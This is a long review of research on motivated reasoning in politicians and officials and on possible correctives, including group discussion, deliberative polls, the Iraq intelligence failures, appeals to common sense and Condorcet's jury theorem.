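Kahan and colleagues found that judges applied a law much the same way whichever political side benefited. Politicians seem less even-handed about the rules of political competition. In 2016, when Barack Obama was president, Senator Lindsey Graham opposed filling a Supreme Court vacancy in an election year, and said he would do the same under a Republican. In 2020 he backed Donald Trump's nominee less than a month before the election. Joe Biden argued against election-year appointments in 1992, supported Obama's in 2016 and denounced Trump's in 2020. Both men said they acted on principle, and because no two vacancies are identical, we can't prove otherwise from such cases.

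In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) ran five experiments with about 300 state legislators, 900 local policy-makers and 1,800 members of the American public. He presented participants with nearly identical situations and changed which party would gain. In three experiments, he varied only whether the respondent's own party was in the majority. In the other two, he measured how much people would give up to oppose undemocratic policies, including one that would in effect ban all their political opponents from running for statewide office.

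When Bram asked about the rights of political minorities in the abstract, politicians were more committed to them than the public was, as earlier researchers had also found. In his specific cases this difference largely disappeared, and politicians and citizens were about equally willing to entrench their own party. Opposing a ban on opponents mattered less to local elected officials than their party winning the next presidential election, but more than their own salaries. Committed ideologues, politicians in closely contested districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening were the most willing to entrench their party.

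This similarity is more convincing than most in Kertzer's collection, because partisan advantage affected the choices of both groups. But the policies were hypothetical, and Bram cites other research that found little support for undemocratic policies among state legislators. The experiments also measured what people wanted, not how they read evidence. A politician may understand what a rule will do and support it for that reason. Even so, a strong wish for one's side to win drives motivated reasoning about politics, and Bram's results suggest that holding office does not weaken that wish.

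### What elites think the public wants

Elites also misjudge public opinion. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians on nine issues. State legislative politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how many of their constituents supported conservative policies, perhaps because Republican voters contacted them more often. According to interviews in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, elites also commonly overestimate how much the public agrees with them.

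In foreign policy, leaders err in the opposite direction. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy leaders and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The leaders came from government, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. The leaders estimated public support for 24 positions, such as sending weapons to Ukraine, and came close to the true figure on only one, the use of force to protect oil supplies. On average, 80% of leaders underestimated support for international engagement and 93% overestimated support for withdrawing from it. Their estimates were almost uncorrelated with actual opinion (0.06), whereas studies of domestic issues found correlations of 0.58 to 0.97.

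An experiment in 2018 tested whether public opinion is simply hard for anyone to estimate. Participants read about an African country that had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians, and learned that NATO either supported or opposed military action. NATO's support raised the public's approval of sending American troops by 19 points, but leaders' estimates of that approval rose by only 4. Members of the public also underestimated public support, but leaders underestimated it by about 15 points more. Experience in government made no consistent difference, and the most educated leaders made the largest errors.

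Even leaders who favoured international engagement underestimated how many Americans agreed with them. Wishful thinking can't easily explain this, since most of these leaders would presumably have welcomed the truth. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the error to a stereotype of the public as isolationist, and the leaders who held that stereotype most strongly made the largest errors in the experiment.

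Confirmation bias might help such a stereotype survive two decades of polls. Kertzer and colleagues cite earlier research finding that elites' image of the public affects which polls they believe. They also cite an account of the American withdrawal from Somalia in 1993, which says the Clinton administration expected the public to turn against the mission, although polls at the time showed that people were much more willing to continue. But the 24 questions measured only what leaders believed, and leaders who had never looked at a poll could have given the same answers.

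Office does seem to help on domestic subjects, where a study by Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians judged public opinion more accurately than the public did. But politicians who know what voters think may still not take it seriously. In two experiments with Swedish politicians, *The Expertise Curse* (Pereira and Öhberg, 2021) found that those with more expertise in a policy area were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them. Pereira and Öhberg think expertise makes politicians more confident in their own positions. Some of that confidence may be justified, since a politician who has worked on hospitals for years probably knows more about them than most voters who write to her. But experts on opposite sides of the same issue were equally ready to dismiss voters who disagreed with them.

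## Does discussion in groups correct bias?

The Swedish politicians who dismissed voters' objections were ignoring people with good reason to look for flaws in the politicians' thinking. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think such opponents do more to correct a bias than private reflection does. In their 2011 paper *Why do humans reason?*, they argue that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people, and only secondarily for working things out alone.

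Mercier and Sperber expect people to be one-sided when they produce arguments and fairer when they judge other people's. On their account, confirmation bias is a normal part of making a case, because someone who wants to convince others looks for reasons that support her own view and neglects the rest. Her listener wants to learn from her without being misled, so he needs to tell good arguments from bad ones.

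If they are right, a group can correct errors that its members would not correct alone. Suppose three advisers each favour a different way of cutting hospital waiting times. Each searches for arguments for his own plan, and the other two look for flaws in it. Together they examine all three plans more thoroughly than any of them would alone, provided that each accepts a better argument when he hears one.

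### The four-card problem

The most striking evidence comes from another puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that would test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7. The 7 breaks the rule if it has a vowel on its back, while nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

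About 10% of people solve this task alone, but about 80% solved it in groups in an experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite. If a group succeeded only when one member already knew the answer and convinced the rest, groups of five would succeed about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Some groups must therefore have worked it out even though nobody started with the right answer. Transcripts of the discussions suggest that most people changed their minds only once the others had convinced them they were wrong, rather than just deferring to the cleverest member. Offering people money for the right answer does not produce a similar improvement.

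People can also solve the puzzle alone if they dislike the rule. In a 2002 experiment, participants tested rules stating that all members of a group shared a trait. When the rule attributed an unflattering trait to their own group, more than half chose the right cards, compared with under 20% of other participants. Similarly, numerate partisans checked the gun-control table when they disliked the answer they saw at first glance. A group with mixed views usually includes someone who dislikes a given claim enough to check it.

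### Conditions and objections

Mercier and Sperber argue that for group discussion to correct bias, members must really disagree and have "a common interest in the truth". A jury may meet both conditions, but a parliamentary debate usually meets only the first because the speakers want to win votes. In an article on expert reasoning, summarised on PhilArchive, Mercier adds that experts also need good enough arguments to work with, which some fields may not supply.

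The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but objects that people now also use it for reflection and important decisions. This dispute matters little for policy, because groups could still outperform individuals even if reasoning evolved for some other purpose. Nor does groups' success at the card problem prove how reasoning evolved.

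A more serious problem is that people often judge arguments unfairly too. The students who read about the death penalty were evaluating other people's research, and they still favoured the studies they agreed with. Mercier and Sperber reply that the students already had an opinion and so were producing arguments for or against each study. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to test if every case of biased judgement counts as producing arguments. The reply also gives little reason to expect discussion to correct politicians' bias, since they nearly always have an opinion before the discussion starts.

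The evidence on groups is also strongest where people care least about the answer, as in choosing which cards to turn over, where nobody's reputation is at stake. For other kinds of task, Mercier and Sperber themselves describe the results as very mixed, and groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow. The Danish councillors who had to justify their answers in writing to an opponent became, if anything, more biased, but the opponent was imaginary and never replied.

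Mercier and Sperber (2019) claim that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. If so, organisations may use discussion less than they should.

### Economists in pairs

Banuri and colleagues tested discussion at an annual retreat for economists from Britain's aid department. Before the morning session, 81 participants each read one version of the minimum-wage table alone. Before the afternoon session, the researchers randomly paired each of the 78 who remained with someone who had seen the same version. Each of the 39 pairs briefly discussed the table and gave a joint answer.

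Accuracy rose by 12% after discussion, but the economists were seeing the same question for the second time, and some may just have redone the sum. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of practice from that of discussion, because nobody answered twice alone. If the rise was 12 percentage points, it could also be due to chance, since the margin of error with 39 pairs is close to 20 points.

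The gain looks modest compared with the gain on the card problem. If half of the economists had been right alone, and each of them always convinced a mistaken partner, 75% of pairs would have been right, a rise of 25 points. The researchers paired people without regard to their politics, so many partners may have agreed from the start. They also reported only overall accuracy, so pairs could have made fewer mistakes while still reading tables with welcome results more accurately than tables with unwelcome ones.

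The World Bank summary of the research reports the 12% rise without mentioning practice. It also claims that discussion eliminated the officials' tendency to keep funding a failing project, but Banuri and colleagues' paper does not report that result.

### Problems with and without a right answer

The same economists took a version of the disease test, in which the wording affects whether people prefer a certain outcome or a gamble. Working alone, they were 17% more likely to choose the gamble when they read about deaths. The difference was slightly larger after discussion, though the increase could be due to chance.

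Banuri and colleagues explain the contrast with a distinction made by Reid Hastie and Cass Sunstein. "Eureka" problems have an answer that everyone recognises once somebody states it. The minimum-wage table is close to this type, because once an economist shows her partner the two percentages, he has little left to argue about.

The disease problem has no such answer. Both treatments save the same number of people on average, so a cautious person can choose one and a bolder person the other without either making a mistake. The error is to choose differently when only the wording changes. But each pair saw only one wording, so neither partner could point out the inconsistency, however long they discussed the problem.

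Most policy questions involve both facts and judgements about what matters. Discussion may show councillors which school has more satisfied parents, but not whether parents' satisfaction matters more than test scores. Danish councillors changed their priorities to suit their side, so if discussion had corrected their arithmetic, they might only have argued about which measure to use instead.

### When everybody already agrees

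Discussion among like-minded people tends to make them more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. Each member knows some arguments for the shared view, hears more from the others, and has no reason to attack them. People may also hide their doubts to fit in.

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought 63 Colorado residents together in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Groups from Boulder, a liberal city, became more liberal on all three subjects, and groups from the conservative city of Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more after the discussion.

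A group can be right to become more extreme after discussion. Suppose five officials begin with no view on whether a bridge is unsafe, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that makes her 70% sure it is. By Bayes' rule, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply together five times, giving about 69 to 1. After sharing what they know, all five should be nearly 99% sure. But if all five had read the same engineer's report, they should still be only 70% sure. The two meetings could sound almost the same, so a group needs to know where each member's opinion came from before it treats agreement as confirmation.

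Mercier and Sperber argue that group polarisation arises in artificial situations, because people who agree rarely bother to argue unless an experimenter or employer makes them. This is less reassuring for governments, whose committees have to meet whether or not anyone disagrees. When members do disagree, discussion often brings them closer. American appeal judges voted more moderately on politically mixed panels, though perhaps for reasons other than persuasion.

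The rules of discussion can also matter. For *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä put Finns with similar views on immigration into groups with a trained moderator, background information and rules about listening to others. They reported that these groups did not become more extreme, and that people who opposed immigration even became more tolerant of it after talking only to one another.

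### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are designed to provide both disagreement and good conditions for discussing it. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, give participants balanced information, divide them into moderated groups and let them question experts from opposing sides. They survey participants before and after.

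In one such poll, America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five national issues, including immigration and health care. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and three colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and came to dislike each other less. A comparison group that did not attend answered the same questions, so events in the news are unlikely to explain the change.

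These results are more encouraging than the Colorado results, but they don't isolate the effect of discussion. Participants also read briefing papers, met experts and knew that researchers were studying them. The main outcome measured was what people wanted, not how accurately they read evidence, and two parties can move closer because both have learned something or are being polite.

Citizens' assemblies resemble deliberative polls, but their members also vote on recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens discussed abortion over several weekends in 2016 and 2017, and 64% voted to allow it without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly may therefore be a good way to settle a moral dispute, but this result is weak evidence about bias, because there is no outside standard for whether members judged correctly.

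Both methods also have an advantage over ordinary politics. Participants don't answer to voters or a party, so they risk much less by changing their minds than a minister does in a cabinet meeting.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because their governments believed it had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Dozens of specialists in several agencies had reviewed the intelligence, and official inquiries later examined why their review had not corrected the mistake they shared.

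The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), led by Lord Butler, describes a report from a new secret source about chemical weapons production. To protect the source, the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign spy agency, showed the report to very few people. They did not include Dr Brian Jones and his staff in defence intelligence, who were among the few people in British intelligence able to judge its technical reliability.

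Jones doubted the firm language about chemical weapons in the government's planned public dossier. His superiors overruled him because they thought a secret report, which he could not see, justified that language. The Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who approve Britain's intelligence assessments, had no reason to know that the experts had not checked the report. The spy agency withdrew the report as unreliable in July 2003, four months after the invasion of Iraq.

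The committee's conventions also hid doubt. Its members agreed on a single set of judgements and did not attach levels of confidence or minority views. A busy minister could easily miss the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows". Some of the main judgements left out warnings that appeared later in the same document.

Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor the officials making policy ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. They had an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had these weapons and was successfully hiding them. The government accused Iraq of lying when it denied having them, and ministers cited its skill at deceiving inspectors when inspectors found little.

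Bayes' rule shows why the belief that Iraq was hiding its weapons did so much damage. Suppose an analyst was 95% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought each round of inspections had a 60% chance of finding them if they existed. After one round that found nothing, she should have been 88% sure, and after three independent rounds only 55%. But if she thought Iraq could hide anything, she would expect inspectors to find nothing either way, and would still be 95% sure however many times they looked.

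Wishful thinking probably does not fully explain the mistake about Iraq's weapons. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Chilcot inquiry that he too had felt Iraq still had banned weapons, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors for years, so the starting belief was reasonable. The failure to test it looks more like confirmation bias, though the wish to justify a war may have made the public statements more certain.

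The Iraq Inquiry points out that a minister could draw different conclusions from the same information, as Robin Cook did when he resigned from the cabinet three days before the invasion. But Cook still thought Iraq probably had biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions, though he disputed that they posed an urgent threat to Britain. The fiercest argument in government was therefore about what to do, and it did little to challenge the shared assumption that Iraq had such weapons.

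American agencies made the same mistake despite more open dissent. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about the technology, thought the tubes were probably for rockets. Their department still agreed, because of other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected that conclusion.

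The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that "group think" had led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive. It also found that analysts had based some assessments on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainties. Each new layer of review could then make the conclusion look better supported, even though much of the evidence was the same. In 2005 a presidential commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements, which again suggests that agreement among experts was a large part of the problem.

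The inquiries took place after the answer was known, and they were not entirely independent, since Chilcot had also sat on Butler's committee. But the withheld report and the unexamined possibility are documented and don't depend on hindsight.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors recommended that challenge should become a routine part of intelligence assessment, and that analysts should keep reasonable alternatives open until they had enough information to dismiss them. A common form of challenge is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in a 2001 experiment that people produced more and better ideas when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. A government may therefore gain more from protecting a real dissenter such as Jones, and showing him the evidence, than from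 asking a colleague to pretend to disagree.

### A year of meetings about a road

*Analysis as Therapy* (2021) examines a more ordinary case than the spectacular failures that inquiries study. Lars Dorren, a public administration researcher, spent about a year observing the team planning a large Dutch infrastructure project. The team included national and regional officials. An outside analyst was writing a report for them on short-term measures to keep traffic flowing, and the figure of 3,250 fewer cars in the rush hour kept coming up.

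At first nobody was attached to the figure. One manager called this way of measuring success old-fashioned. From October, as new versions of the report arrived, national and regional officials disagreed about it. National officials took the figure seriously and worried that the measures would fall short. Regional officials, whose governments employed most of the staff running the measures, wanted to let those staff get on with their work. They questioned the figure's source and suggested that it came "out of nowhere". One of them had already advised his political superior to invest in some of the measures, and did not want to tell him that they had no effect.

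The team decided to tell the politicians overseeing the project about its progress but not its predicted results. The programme manager then raised the question again, and the team repeated the argument at later meetings.

A deadline finally changed the regional officials' position, although the analyst had not fundamentally changed the report. As a meeting with the politicians approached, the officials began quoting 3,250 to project staff as a target. One complained that giving 3,250 people a gift card to stay off the road would be cheaper.

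Dorren and Böhme (2023), in *The practice of motivated reasoning*, conclude that officials' attitudes shaped how they read the report but that their circumstances could override those attitudes. The experiments on councillors and aid officials measured each person only once, so they could not have detected circumstances later overriding a person's attitudes. However, Dorren and Böhme followed only one team and had to infer what people believed from what they said in meetings.

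The officials seem to have met Mercier and Sperber's conditions, since they disagreed and all wanted the project to succeed. But they worked for different governments, and the same figure could embarrass one and help another. A regional official may have doubted the forecast all along and quoted it later to put pressure on staff. If so, he was bargaining, and a better argument about traffic would not have changed what he said.

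## Accumulated common sense as a corrective

The Dutch officials could challenge one another because they sat in the same meetings. Many people who judge evidence do it alone and need another check on their thinking. Common sense is the oldest candidate. An official who suspects she wants a forecast to be true can ask what most people would make of it, or what her department usually does in such cases.

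Common sense can mean beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that fire burns. It can mean customs and working rules that have survived long use, such as not letting anyone judge a dispute in which he has an interest. It can also mean the pooled judgement of many people, as measured by a vote or an average, even if few of them would have reached it alone. A politician who calls a tax cut common sense claims that nearly everyone believes in it, when he may only mean that his party has always liked it.

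### Beliefs that nearly everyone shares

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used common sense to answer David Hume, who had argued that reason cannot prove even that a world exists outside our minds. Reid replied that all argument has to start somewhere, and he started from principles "which the constitution of our nature leads us to believe" (quoted in Epoché, 2023) and which people rely on every day without being able to justify them. New World Encyclopedia's *Philosophy of Common Sense* lists his tests for such a principle: everyone believes it except some philosophers and the insane, and anyone who denies it ends up in contradiction and deserves ridicule. Reid thought ordinary people were as competent as scholars to judge these matters.

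In the twentieth century the English philosopher G. E. Moore applied the idea to arguments. He was surer that he had hands than he was of the premises of any proof that he had none, so he could reject such a proof before finding its mistake. Probability supports his reasoning, since an argument with six independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, has a more than one in four chance of containing a false one.

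Accumulated common sense could protect able people in particular, since they are good at building a case for whatever they want to believe. A treasury adviser who concludes that free bus travel will raise more money in fares should look for the mistake in his reasoning, even if each step seems sound.

Philosophers have disputed whether shared belief deserves this authority. According to van Woudenberg and Peels's *Introduction*, Immanuel Kant held that nobody should appeal to common sense to settle a philosophical dispute. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that Moore did not strictly know the things he listed, and that they merely "stand fast" for us as part of how we inquire into anything else. Lemos's *Two criticisms of the commonsense tradition* defends Moore's side against both. For policy, a bigger problem is that these principles cover so little. Reid's list supports the belief that care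 homes exist, which no Danish councillor doubted, but it can't settle who should run them.

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured how far agreement extends beyond such basics in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 statements that somebody had treated as obvious, including proverbs and lines from news articles and political campaign emails. Each of 2,046 online participants read 50 of them and said whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would.

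Whiting and Watts scored each statement on consensus and awareness. Consensus is 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of people who agree with the statement, so it is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Awareness is the share who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The overall score is the square root of their product. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, give two examples from the data. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and everyone expected most others to agree, so it scored 0.88. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 of 21 people agreed, so it would have scored at most 0.38 even if all 21 had predicted the majority view correctly.

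Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. According to Liu's (2024) summary of *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, technology, natural science and geography scored above philosophy, social science and religion. Statements people wrote when asked for examples of common sense also scored higher than those from other sources, including the campaign emails. Agreement was therefore weakest on the kind of subject politicians argue about.

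Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who shared the same set of beliefs. In a sample of 50 statements, about 8% of people gave the same answers on a quarter of them, and almost nobody did on half. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had to predict most of the answers with a statistical model that tended to overstate agreement. But the measure is very strict. If 81% of people gave the same answer to each of 12 unrelated statements, only 8% would give it to all 12. So people may agree widely on each statement and still not share one body of common sense.

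Knowledge at Wharton reports that age, education and political leaning made little difference to how closely people's views matched the majority's, while people who were good at reading others' thoughts matched it more closely. But people are often wrong about what others believe. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from Whiting and Watts's CSSLab, shows that people overestimated how widely others shared religious beliefs, though they judged agreement on technical subjects well. An official who relies only on her own idea of common sense may therefore mistake her opinions for widely shared ones.

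Nearly everyone once believed that the sun went round the earth, so agreement does not make a belief true. *Common sense, scientific images, and the aesthetic mode of knowing* describes how scientists trusted common sense in the eighteenth century but lost confidence in it as physics moved further from everyday experience.

### Customs that have survived long use

The British MP Edmund Burke defended inherited institutions in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's own stock of reason was small, and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Earlier generations had tried old institutions in circumstances no living reformer had seen, so a reformer who saw no purpose in one should first suspect his own ignorance. Burke accepted that states must change to survive, but he wanted gradual repairs, so that people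 could see the effect of each before making the next.

The twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a mechanism by which common sense could accumulate. Communities followed different rules about property, contracts and honesty, and those with more useful rules prospered. Others joined or imitated them, so the rules spread although nobody had designed them or fully understood why they worked. A rule can therefore contain knowledge that none of its followers could put into words. Hayek did not think age alone justified a rule, and wrote an essay explaining why he was not a conservative. His argument depends on people being free to try different rules and copy the better ones.

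A custom can correct an individual's bias because it existed before the case he cares about. A mayor who promised voters a tram line may sincerely believe his department's cost estimate. But if the city has always had a different department check such estimates, his hopes for the tram did not shape that practice.

People often keep a custom without knowing the reason for it. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead retells a story about a remedy on Java for children with night blindness. Villagers dropped the juice of a lightly roasted lamb's liver into the child's eyes. Visiting researchers could not see how this would help until they watched some treatments and saw the villagers feed the child the rest of the liver afterwards. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which these children lacked. The villagers didn't count the meal as part of the treatment, so a reformer who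 kept only what they called the remedy would have removed the part that cured the children.

This remedy could last because parents could see that it worked. A night-blind child who gets enough vitamin A usually sees better in the dark within days. Customs about building, cooking and farming are tested in a similar way, since a badly built roof falls in and a badly stored harvest rots. People drop the methods that fail, or at least stop copying neighbours who use them.

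Bloodletting shows what happens without such a test. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people with a certain fever recover without treatment, but only 85 recover if a doctor bleeds them. A doctor who bleeds 20 of them a year will see 17 recoveries instead of 18. He can't notice the difference, and the patients who recover are grateful to him. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 700 patients who had been bled and 700 who had not. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis began making similar counts of pneumonia patients, and found that bleeding helped much less than his colleagues believed.

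Custom corrects errors whose harm is large, quick and easy to trace, but it can preserve other errors for centuries. Errors in most disputed policies are of the second kind because the results come slowly and have many possible causes, which is also why officials seldom learn much from these policies. A department that rushes to spend the rest of its budget every March never sees what the money could have bought in June, so it has no reason to stop.

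A harmful custom can also survive when everyone sees the harm. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which caused lasting pain and disability. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families continued because a daughter with unbound feet would not find a husband, so no family could safely stop alone. Where groups of families promised one another to stop and to let their sons marry women with unbound feet, the practice ended within about a generation. The girls, who suffered most, had no say. An old custom may therefore have lasted only because the people it harms can't leave it.

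Inherited wisdom also lets a biased person choose the saying that suits them. Depending on whether they want to act at once, ministers can recall either "he who hesitates is lost" or "look before you leap". Danish councillors changed which measure of a school's performance they treated as most important when this suited their side, and proverbs are easier to swap than test scores. A custom restrains people best when it names the cases it applies to, as the rule about checking cost estimates does.

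### Common sense as a starting point

Bayes' rule does not determine what people should believe before they see the evidence. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, credited Reid in an Econlib piece (2005) with a simple answer, that people should take their starting beliefs, or priors, from common sense.

Beckstead's version is more selective. He recommends that a person hold the view that a wide range of trustworthy people would hold if they knew what she knows and were trying to be right. She should first find out what such people think, then ask how they would respond to her own information. She may disagree with them, provided she has evidence that would change their minds.

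Beckstead would identify trustworthy people by signs that many others would accept, such as success in a field where bad judgement has serious consequences, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the ablest tenth of those who attended elite universities. He would also pay more attention to people's conclusions than to their reasons, since the Javanese villagers had a good practice but a bad explanation for it. He quotes an opposing view from the investor Ray Dalio, who cared only about other people's reasoning.

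A further safeguard is to try to persuade a broad group of able people. Winning an argument against one person is not enough. A brilliant creationist could beat an ordinary school pupil in a debate about evolution, but the pupil should hardly change his mind, because he knows that many people understand the subject better than either of them. If someone can't persuade a broad group of able people, his view is more likely to be mistaken.

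Critics often object that received opinion is frequently wrong, but Beckstead replies that this matters only if one's own judgement is better. Someone who trusts his own hunches about philosophy because people reason badly about it would need some evidence that he is an exception. On farm subsidies, knowing more than most people about what economists think might count as such evidence.

*Regarding the use of common sense when evaluating research claims* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, similarly argues that weak statistical evidence for a surprising finding gives little reason to abandon what we already believed, especially when selective analysis could explain the result. Suppose common sense gives a 5% chance to the claim that sitting near a window makes jurors more lenient, and a small study is three times as likely to find such an effect if the claim is true. The study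 raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which makes the claim about 14% likely.

This resembles confirmation bias, since the reader gives her existing belief a lot of weight. But she shares that belief with others, so she can't choose it to suit herself. This protection weakens if she only imagines what trustworthy people would say. Elites commonly overestimate how much the public agrees with them, and they could easily make the same mistake about each other.

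Beckstead concedes that his method works less well for politics and religion, where people rarely try hard to be accurate. He adds that good reasoning matters relatively little in these areas, because people usually try to be accurate when their own interests depend on it. This argument is less reassuring for a finance minister, whose mistakes mostly harm other people.

A trustworthy group can also lean one way, as a scientific consensus can, and anyone who defers to it will lean the same way. American officials were about as divided by party as the public, so the answer would depend on which officials one consulted.

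### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much a group can gain from pooling its members' judgements. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, above one half, and the voters' mistakes are independent. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is *p*³, or 17%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 41%. The majority is therefore right 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one member.

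The majority's advantage grows with the size of the group, because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 55%. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and in very large groups it is almost certain to be right. Unlike discussion, pooling votes doesn't require people to meet or exchange reasons.

Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters usually share causes of error, such as a misleading witness, the newspapers they read or their training. One voter's error is therefore a sign that others have been misled too.

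Suppose that on one question in five the public shares a misconception, and each voter is then right only 35% of the time. On the other questions each is right 60% of the time. Average accuracy is still 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 60% = 55%, so a test of individual voters would find no difference from Condorcet's case. The majority's accuracy is very different once the group is large:

| Number of voters | Independent errors | Shared misconception on one question in five |
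|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 78% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 80% |

When there is no misconception, the majority of 101 voters is right 98% of the time. When there is one, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, because a large group almost always votes the way its members lean, even when that leaning is mistaken. Adding more voters can't make the majority right more than 80% of the time.

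The *Jury Theorems* entry gives the general rule that, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that its members' shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. In the example, teaching voters enough to be right 70% of the time on the easy questions would not raise this limit, but halving the number of questions on which they share a misconception would raise it to 90%.

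Larger groups still do better than small ones in this example. *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2010) shows the same for groups under more realistic assumptions than Condorcet's. The result holds only if voters face helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones. If misconceptions were the norm, adding voters would make the majority less likely to be right. For example, a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 45% of the time is right only about 16% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that nobody should invoke the theorem without some evidence that the voters are competent.

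One influential voice can cancel the accuracy a group gains from its size. *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a certain probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a 55% chance of being right unaided, and each voter copies the leader one time in five. The others are then each right 64% of the time when the leader is right and 44% of the time when he is wrong. The majority of a very large electorate will therefore almost always agree with the leader, so it is right 55% of the time, no more often than one person choosing alone. Copying him one time in ten would have the same effect if the electorate were large enough. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews work on such limits, which apply however many people vote.

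### Laypeople and experts predicting research results

Predicting research results is a good test of pooled common sense because the predictions can be checked against something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) described 27 well-known findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. Other researchers had already tried to replicate the findings, and several of the replications had failed. Participants guessed which had succeeded and were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

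Guessing would be right half the time, so intuition helped, but not by much. *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports the researchers' explanation that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to hold up. People did better with common sense and data together than with common sense alone, much as Bayes' rule would suggest. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 101 people who were each right 59% of the time would have been right on about 97% of the findings. But people who find the same story appealing will probably make the same mistake, so pooling their judgments likely helped less than that.

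DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics and non-experts to forecast the results of an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. The forecasters predicted how hard the workers would try in each of 15 conditions, which motivated them with different payments or with psychological methods such as telling them how well others had done.

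The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging forecasts, like averaging the results of studies, lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true figure is 2,000 and three people guess 1,700, 1,900 and 2,300, their average is 1,967, which is closer than any of the three guesses.

Experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the conditions. An official who only has to choose the best of several programmes may therefore do nearly as well by polling laypeople as by asking a panel of professors. Deciding whether the best programme is worth its cost requires the experts' estimates. Academics with more citations, higher rank or experience of similar experiments were no more accurate than the others, which is another reason to average many experts' predictions instead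 of looking for the most eminent expert.

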